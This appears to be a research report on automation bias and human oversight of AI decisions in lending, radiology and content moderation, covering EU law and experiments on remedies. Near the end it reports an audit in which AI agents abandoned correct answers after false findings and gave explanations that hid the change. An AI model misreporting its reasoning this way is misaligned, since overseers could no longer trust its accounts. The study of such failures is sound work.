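People can be aware of a bias and still follow it. The European bankers and recruiters who were warned that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed an AI without that warning. Article 14 also protects applicants only indirectly, since it gives them no procedure for contesting a decision.

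Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

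Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It can therefore cover decisions in which a loan officer confirms a score, where the GDPR's protection is least certain. A bank would have to explain what part the score played in the decision as well as how the software calculated it. An officer who had merely accepted the score would find it hard to claim independent judgement.

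The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties by amending the AI Act in July 2026, less than a month before many of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The rules for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

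As of December 2026, lenders and hospitals therefore do not yet have to use systems that meet Article 14. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. That article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Union originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the Act, including Article 86, to apply. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for those systems do not apply for another year. A borrower who invoked Article 86 now would probably first have to argue that it was in force.

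### What does the law assume about reviewers?

Rules that require a human reviewer often take for granted that the reviewer will notice mistakes and correct them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, disputes this. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes through a series of mistaken assumptions and illustrates each with a case. These five bear most directly on challenges:

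| Assumption | Case that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system | Police in Durham, England, made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed a tool's prediction of reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An external group advised on the algorithm that adjusted English exam grades in 2020 but had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
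| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Advisers in Polish job centres could change a job seeker's category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Reviewers want to protect the people affected | Australian officials issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

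In the English exam case, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The case shows that an organisation can consult people about an automated system without giving them any power over its results. The Polish advisers formally had that power, so a job seeker who complained would have been dealing with someone entitled to help.

The EDPS argues that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the decision is automated. They would then have to show that their oversight works, instead of pointing to an employee's signature. The EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a refused borrower cannot rely on this presumption in court. The presumption would, however, address the same gap as the broader reading of the Schufa ruling.

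The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system and intentions that fit the role. The Australian officials did not meet the last condition because their employer wanted notices sent quickly. An applicant can't tell from a refusal letter which condition was not met.

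The EDPS chose these cases because they went wrong, so they show that oversight can fail in many ways, but not how often it does. Several of its other examples, such as a self-driving car and a passenger aircraft, involve people with only seconds to react. Someone reviewing a loan refusal usually has more time, so those examples are less relevant to credit appeals than the Polish and Australian cases.

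### Removed posts: three chances to object

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users in the EU a three-part appeal procedure, which is more complete than what most borrowers have.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts and the legal or contractual rule behind the decision. Where relevant, the statement must also disclose whether the platform used automation to find the post or decide what to do with it. A user can therefore learn that software flagged the post, even if a moderator made the final decision.

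Article 20 requires platforms other than small ones to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after the decision. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform leaves the post up. They can therefore challenge an omission error, whereas a borrower or patient may never discover one. The platform must handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not decide them solely by automated means.

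That rule guarantees some human involvement, but it does not guarantee a fresh judgement, because the platform does not have to hide the original flag or the first moderator's verdict from the person who handles the complaint. The second reviewer of the wampum belt post could have satisfied such a rule while confirming a plainly wrong removal.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays at most a nominal fee, and the platform normally bears the costs if the user wins. The body's members have no moderation quota and no colleague's decision to defend, so they have less reason to defer to the platform. But they may still see the software's label or the platform's reasons before they judge the post.

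The body cannot force the platform to restore anything, because its decisions are not binding. A user who wants a binding decision has to go to court. Even if the platform restores a post about a protest or an election, the post may have lost most of its value by then.

The share of disputes that users win before these bodies would be a poor estimate of how often moderators are wrong, as is the reversal rate on internal appeals. But if users won often, that would be a reason to examine the platform's internal reviewers, who had rejected the same complaints.

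### Can patients see what the AI found?

A refused borrower or a user whose post has disappeared knows that something went wrong, but a woman whose mammogram has been cleared has no reason to question the result. If the radiologist missed a tumour because the software did not mark it, she may find out only when symptoms appear. Patients can therefore question a recall or an unnecessary biopsy much sooner than a missed tumour.

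A patient may not know that the clinic used AI. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decisions covered by Article 22, but a decision is hard to describe as solely automated when a radiologist has read and cleared the scan. Article 86 of the AI Act will not cover most radiology software either, because it applies to the uses listed in Annex III, and such software usually counts as high-risk through the separate route for regulated products.

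Patients have a better chance of learning what the software found if they ask for their records. The GDPR gives people a general right to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a decision was automated. An AI score stored under a patient's name is information about that patient's health, so this right should cover it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU indicated that the right can extend to a profile a company generated itself. American patients have a comparable right to records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. Neither right helps much if the hospital has not kept the software's output.

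Even with the marks, the patient may not learn how the radiologist used them. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations let radiologists overrule the AI without explaining why in the report. If the software marked a tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the report may not mention the disagreement. The German software with the safety net required radiologists to accept or reject each alert, which leaves a record of the decision but not the reasoning.

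Requiring people to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the AI could make them defer to it more, as it can with loan officers. A Chinese lender avoided this imbalance by making officers write down their reasons even when they agreed with the AI, but this added paperwork.

Patients have one advantage over borrowers because another radiologist can examine the same images. That radiologist should see them without the AI's marks and before reading the first report, so that the second opinion is independent of the first. In the double-reading experiment described earlier, second readers who saw a first reader's marks often missed the same cancers, although some of those tumours were simply hard to see.

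If a screening programme stopped having radiologists read the scans that AI rates as lowest risk, the decision to clear those scans would be automated. Article 22 has stricter rules for automated decisions based on health data. If a court found the effect on the patient significant enough, the programme would need either her explicit consent or a law allowing such decisions for reasons of substantial public interest. Patients could therefore gain rights that they do not have while a radiologist looks briefly at each scan and agrees with the AI.

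### Does a person's involvement make people less likely to object?

People may also be more willing to accept a machine's verdict when a person has approved it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* with customers of a large German savings bank. In the experiment, the customers received advice on whether to invest in other people's loans, and were not applying for credit themselves.

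In the first stage, 27 bankers assessed loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk ratings. They changed some of the AI's advice, but their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second stage, customers at two branches had €100 to invest in each of ten loans. They made each decision once without advice and once with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. The last two groups received identical advice. The main analysis compared the first two groups, which had 87 customers in total.

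For the four loans on which the AI and the banker gave the same advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for other differences, the banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans, while the smaller increase for safer ones could have been due to chance.

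Customers followed the banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew the banker had used AI. This suggests they were responding to the banker's presence, not to the idea that a person and a machine make a good team. A follow-up online experiment linked the effect to emotional trust and found no sign that people expected the banker to make the advice more accurate.

Customers benefited from the extra trust here because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved. That figure comes from a logarithmic measure in which large losses weigh heavily, so it does not mean the average customer ended up with 45% more euros. Yang and colleagues also warn that customers could be worse off if a banker's involvement led them to trust an unreliable AI.

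The customers in this experiment had not been refused anything, and they could ignore the advice without complaining to anyone, so the result is only weak evidence about appeals. If the same reaction occurs when a bank turns somebody down, a letter signed by a loan officer might discourage applicants from objecting, even if the officer had added nothing to the model's decision. Researchers could test this by varying the signature on refusal letters and counting the appeals.

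### What a quick human check can do

One advantage of a brief review that nearly always confirms the machine is accuracy, if the machine is better than the reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who confirmed everything would get 900 right, while one who ignored the machine and started again would get 800. A fresh judgement is valuable on appeal when the reviewer has information that the machine lacked or can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

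Deferring to the model also makes decisions more consistent. Applicants with the same finances get the same answer if reviewers rarely depart from the model, whereas the Chinese officers made less profitable decisions about borrowers from their own province. An appeal that depends on finding a sympathetic officer favours people who are confident, well connected or good at arguing. Consistency stops being a benefit if the model treats a group unfairly, because reviewers will then repeat that unfairness every time.

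A named employee also gives people somebody to contact. The employee can notice that a credit file contains a stranger's debt, explain which document is missing, or pass an unusual case to a specialist, all without having to question the model's prediction. An applicant with a simple data error may prefer a correction today to a thorough review next month.

A lender can offer a brief data check to everyone who complains about a refusal because each check takes so little time. If it receives 10,000 complaints a year, spending two minutes on each takes about 333 hours, while a 30-minute review of each takes 5,000. If 1,000 of the complaints contain new information or dispute the model's reasoning, the lender could briefly check all 10,000 and then fully review those 1,000 in about 833 hours. It would still have to tell the other 9,000 people that somebody had checked their data but had not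 reconsidered the refusal.

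## What reduces harmful deference?

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer decided correctly in 873 of the 900 cases the machine got right and 45 of the 100 it got wrong. If a warning made the reviewer more sceptical, those figures might change to 850 and 60. The reviewer would then accept fewer of the machine's errors but get 910 cases right overall instead of 918. A good remedy should therefore reduce errors when the machine is wrong, keep the gains when it is right, and take little time. Few experiments measure all three.

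*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did a realistic version of their own job than when online workers did tasks they had no stake in. So a design that works by getting bored online workers to pay attention may do little for radiologists who are already trying hard.

### Deciding first

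Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs on online participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One design asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped them most.

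Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. The accuracy figures below cover the findings on which experts rarely disagree, because the right answers are most reliable for those findings.

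| | AI shown from the start | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

Deciding first took no longer, which surprised the researchers. At face value, it lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. These differences are small enough to be chance. But the radiologists who decided first resisted wrong advice mainly because they rarely changed their minds at all. They changed just 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed.

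In a more recent experiment, deciding first gave no protection. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

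Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, participants who decided first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's verdict first got 65%. The first group's unaided accuracy had not declined significantly, so they were giving up correct judgements. Their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led participants to doubt their own hearing instead of the software.

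Recording a first judgement lets a hospital measure harmful deference but doesn't reliably prevent it. The veterinary radiologists held on to their first judgements and the people listening to heart sounds did not, possibly because the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, while nearly half of the listeners had none. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage after a first reading as before one. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, also mentions work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

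### Explanations

An explanation can help people catch a machine's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A radiologist can check a box around a suspected fracture in a second, but a loan officer may need longer to check a list of 30 factors behind a credit score than to read the application.

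Even an explanation that is easy to check can fail to reduce harmful deference. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the suspicious area on the patient's image, and others saw a global one, which compared the image with typical examples of the disease. When the advice was right, physicians with local explanations performed better and spent less time considering it. But physicians trusted local explanations more readily whether the advice was right or wrong, and these explanations did not reduce the errors they made when it was wrong.

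*Who Does What?* cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. Showing people arguments on both sides seems safer than showing a single rationale, since it helped the German volunteers and the crowd workers who judged online posts. In lending, showing the algorithm's rationale helped when evaluators also had plenty of information to check it against.

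### Several options or one recommendation?

If a single verdict is too persuasive, a designer might offer several options and let the person choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each of up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible choice in advance.

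| Advice from the AI | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format produced a statistically significant improvement over working alone, but physicians with a single recommendation did significantly better than those with a list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected the opposite. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different dose, which was optimal much more often than choices further away. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Those who saw several options complained that these contradicted each other.

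Physicians still relied too much on the AI when it gave a single recommendation. They chose its exact plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. They did well overall because they also adjusted many of the poor recommendations. A person can follow advice on a dose or a credit limit part of the way, as the trade creditors did with their slider, but a moderator who must either remove a post or leave it up cannot.

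### A yes or no instead of a score

In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), the remedy was to show people less information. About 150 American loan specialists decided whether to approve applicants from a real lender's files, earning 10 cents for each correct decision. Each judged ten applications under each of five conditions.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
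|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The specialists were four percentage points more accurate when they saw only whether the probability passed 50% than when they saw the probability itself, or about three points after adjusting for differences between applications. They also decided about 7% faster. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from approving creditworthy people they would otherwise have refused.

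Less information can lead to better decisions. For example, suppose a specialist weights their own estimate at 60% and the AI's at 40%, and approves anyone whose combined figure is at least 50%. Suppose also that AI scores above 50% average 80%, and scores below 50% average 20%. A specialist who learns only that the score is above 50% treats it as 80%.

| Specialist's own estimate | AI's score | Combined figure with the full score | Combined figure with yes or no |
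|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 48%, refuse | 56%, approve |
| 40% | 95% | 62%, approve | 56%, approve |
| 60% | 40% | 52%, approve | 44%, refuse |
| 75% | 5% | 47%, refuse | 53%, approve |

If the specialist has no information that the AI lacks, the best policy is to approve only applicants who score above 50%. With the full score, this specialist gets the first and third applicants wrong by giving the AI too little weight. The yes-or-no message corrects both decisions because it groups these borderline scores with much stronger ones, making the AI's prediction seem more certain. It leaves the second decision unchanged but makes the fourth wrong, because it hides how bad the score was. The method works if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong. A threshold of 30% or 70% works less well because the message no longer shows which decision the score supports.

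The specialists in the experiment saw only the loan amount, the applicant's age, income and time in the job, and a few other figures, all of which the AI also had. Their own estimates added nothing to the AI's score in predicting who would repay. Following the AI every time would have been right in 82% of cases. The specialists relied on the AI too little, and the yes-or-no message helped by making them defer more.

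The same message could do harm where the officer knows more than the model, because it can make a borderline score look decisive and lead the officer to give up a better judgement. Suppose an applicant scores 45%, but the officer has learned of a severance payment and estimates 60%. If the officer sees the full score, the combined figure is 54% and the loan is approved. If the officer sees only "below 50%", the combined figure is 44% and the loan is refused. The error can also run the other way. Suppose an applicant scores 55%, but the officer suspects a forged payslip and estimates 40%. The combined figure is 46% with the full score, so the officer refuses the loan, but 56% with only "above 50%", so the officer approves it.

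Fogliato and colleagues found that a flag can strongly sway people even when they can also see the score behind it. Their software flagged any finding it scored at 60% or more. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, 48% reported findings that scored just above that threshold, compared with 20% for findings just below it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that a yes-or-no message can also help people who trust the AI too much, but only if the designer knows what the person already believes about each case and sets the threshold to match. Their experiment did not test this, and they plan further experiments in which people have private information. They cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which simplifying the AI's output did not help online participants. Content moderation is more like fact-checking than lending, so platforms have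 little reason yet to expect a benefit.

### Dividing the cases

Another way to avoid harmful deference is to let the machine decide some cases alone and have a person decide the rest without seeing its verdict. In learned deferral, developers train a system to assign the cases, using past cases with the machine's verdict, a person's unaided verdict and the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues' findings on the mistakes radiologists make when updating their judgments are an argument for dividing cases this way.

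Whether this works depends on how accurately the system predicts which cases the machine will get wrong. In the earlier example, the machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the person, working alone, gets 800. Suppose the system sends the person 200 difficult cases, of which the machine would get 120 right and the person gets 170. The machine gets 780 of the other 800 right, which brings the combined total to 950.

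| Who decides | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 800 |
| Machine alone | 900 |
| Person who sees the machine's advice on every case | 918 |
| Machine on 800 cases, person on the 200 difficult ones | 950 |
| Machine on 800 cases, person on 200 chosen at random | 880 |

When the person and the machine decide together, they get 18 more cases right than the machine alone. Dividing the work does better than that if the person gets more than 18 extra cases right among the 200 they take, which means being more than nine percentage points more accurate than the machine on them. Here the person is 25 points more accurate. If the 200 cases are chosen at random, the person is ten points less accurate than the machine, and dividing the work does worse than using the machine alone.

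Dividing the cases also saves the most time of these remedies, since the person reads only 200 of them, but nobody sees the machine's 20 mistakes on the other 800. A joint decision is better when people have fresh information about many cases or are good at spotting the machine's errors. The best possible joint result in this example was 980.

A lender can compare its officers with the model only on applicants it approved, because it can't observe whether the others would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Dreyfuss and Hoong also note that a lender can't divide cases this way if the law or its own rules require a person to make every final decision. A milder version is to withhold the recommendation only when the machine is unsure. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which this improves decisions because people dread making a mistake after going against advice.

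### Prefilled reports and the effort of disagreeing

Some software fills in the form as well as giving advice. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students each reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers compared the reports with the majority vote of six experts, using a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

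| How they reported | Agreement with the experts | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 |
| Blank template | 0.60 | 37 |
| Template prefilled by AI | 0.71 | 25 |

The template saved more time than the AI did. Prefilling it with the AI's findings improved the reports, especially those of less experienced readers, and eye movements over the X-ray did not differ significantly between the two templates. But the AI alone scored 0.81, higher than the readers who edited its findings. Khoobi and colleagues take this gap as evidence that readers examined the prefilled findings critically. Readers did change some of the findings, but on average their changes moved the reports further from the experts' view.

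A prefilled report therefore passes two of the tests, keeping much of the gain and saving time. The averages don't show what readers did with findings that the AI had filled in wrongly. Readers may also miss findings that the AI left out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports an older experiment on labelling medical notes, in which experts corrected the software's errors but took less initiative themselves, which could lead to omission errors.

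Prefilling also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because a reader can accept a finding by doing nothing but has to act to change it. The 2,784 annotators in *Bias in the Loop* corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*. People sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors.

Designers can make agreeing with the machine take as much effort as disagreeing. A reporting template could require a click to confirm each finding as well as to change it, much as the Chinese lender required written reasons for every decision. This adds time to every case, including the many in which the machine is right. Making it easier to disagree takes less time, and the trade creditors' slider is one of the few such changes that researchers have tested in real work.

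### Checking the checkers

A bank could also test its reviewers by planting errors in the AI's output, counting how many they find and sharing the results anonymously. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports this proposal from the consultant Leigh Coney, who also suggests studying real errors that reviewers missed, rotating reviewers between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" or bringing in outside experts. The article gives no evidence that any of these proposals works. It also cites a survey of 230 American bank professionals, in which 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer.

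Planting errors among a machine's recommendations could help measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which can't be learned from ordinary records if nobody knows where the mistakes are. If a bank planted 50 errors and its staff caught 30, it could estimate a detection rate of 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Planting errors may also give reviewers more reason to keep looking, because there are more mistakes to find. But reviewers who expect planted errors might start rejecting good advice, so the bank should also count wrongly rejected recommendations. It would have to remove the planted errors before they affected a real applicant.

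Blind re-review, in which someone judges finished cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, can reveal deference as well as errors. If the first reviewer agreed with the machine's wrong verdicts far more often than the blind reviewer did, the first reviewer was probably deferring. The method needs large samples when the machine is accurate, since 500 re-reviewed cases would include only about 50 errors by a machine that is right 90% of the time. An override audit takes less work because it examines only the cases in which a person disagreed with the machine, but that also means it can't find overreliance. *Bias in the Loop* suggests watching for people who accept every machine verdict or reject every one, which takes almost no time but catches only the most extreme reviewers.

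Organisations also need to test the machine, because the people who use it may not notice when it gets worse. Only six of the 48 participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, even though its last ten answers were all wrong. Another 12 said so when the researchers asked them directly. The researchers argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures, because they can track results across many patients.

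A screening programme could keep a set of past scans with known outcomes and test each new software version on it before use. If the old version missed 20 of the 200 cancers in the set and the new one missed 40, the programme would find out before any radiologist relied on the update. In the earlier screening example, a change of that size turned the software's net benefit into a net loss. Once the set exists, radiologists don't have to read any scans for the test. But old scans won't show a problem caused by a new X-ray machine, so the programme also has to add recent ones.

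### A second machine as reviewer

A second machine might help people notice the first one's mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The rating was based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

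Physicians shown the traffic light and accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is one of the better results among the remedies here, but it averages over sound and faulty recommendations and doesn't separate the effects of the two aids. A green light on a wrong recommendation could make overreliance worse, and models trained on similar data may well give each other's mistakes a green light.

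AI systems can also defer. In August 2026, Roy and colleagues tested AI agents (language models that can use other software) on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each agent first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an optional image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table counts only questions the agent had first answered correctly.

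| Agent's model | Gave up the right answer after the false tool result | Gave up the right answer after the false claim from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 almost always resisted the false tool result but usually deferred to the radiologist. Making its own decision first did not prevent this. The radiologist's name may not explain the difference, because the two findings also reached the agents in different ways. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false results in those cases. The audit is also small, and Roy and colleagues stopped far short of their planned 251 questions.

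In their explanations, the agents almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding, and they often cited the image as the reason for the new answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape, then reported after the false claim that the dome shape was gone. Someone who read only the final explanation could not tell that the agent had changed its answer. Telling the agents to check automated findings against the image reduced Haiku's reversals from 15 to nine, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

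A hospital that uses an agent as a reviewer should therefore have it judge the image before it receives any other opinion, and should store that first verdict. Otherwise, the agent could defer to a radiologist's mistaken report instead of catching the mistake.

### Which remedies have researchers tested in each setting?

"Not tested" in this table means that none of the studies discussed here tested the remedy in that kind of work.

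| Remedy | Radiology | Credit | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Tested, with little or no protection against wrong advice | Partly tested. Colombian committees decided before seeing a score and rarely changed their minds | Not tested |
| Explanations | Tested. Local ones helped when the AI was right, but also won trust when it was wrong | Tested. They helped evaluators who had rich information | Tested. They made no clear difference to professionals' accuracy, while two-sided arguments helped lay people |
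| Yes or no instead of a score | Not tested | Tested. It raised accuracy where officers knew nothing beyond the AI's data | Not tested, and it did not help in fact-checking |
| Dividing the cases | Partly tested. Screening programmes have sorted scans by AI score, but radiologists still read them | Some lenders do it, but its effect on errors is not tested | Tested with crowd workers, who chose in advance where a model could act |
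| Prefilled forms | Tested, but without separate results for wrong entries | Not tested | Not tested |
| Making disagreement easier | Not tested | Tested with trade creditors, whose customers then defaulted less | Not tested on moderators, though reviewers of AI labels corrected less when it took more work |
| Planted errors | Used in experiments to measure deference, but not tested as a remedy | Proposed, not tested | Not tested |
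| Blind re-review | Not tested as a remedy | Not tested | Recommended by the Oversight Board as an audit, not tested as a remedy |
| A second machine as reviewer | Tested on AI agents, but not on radiologists who use them | Not tested | Proposed, not tested |
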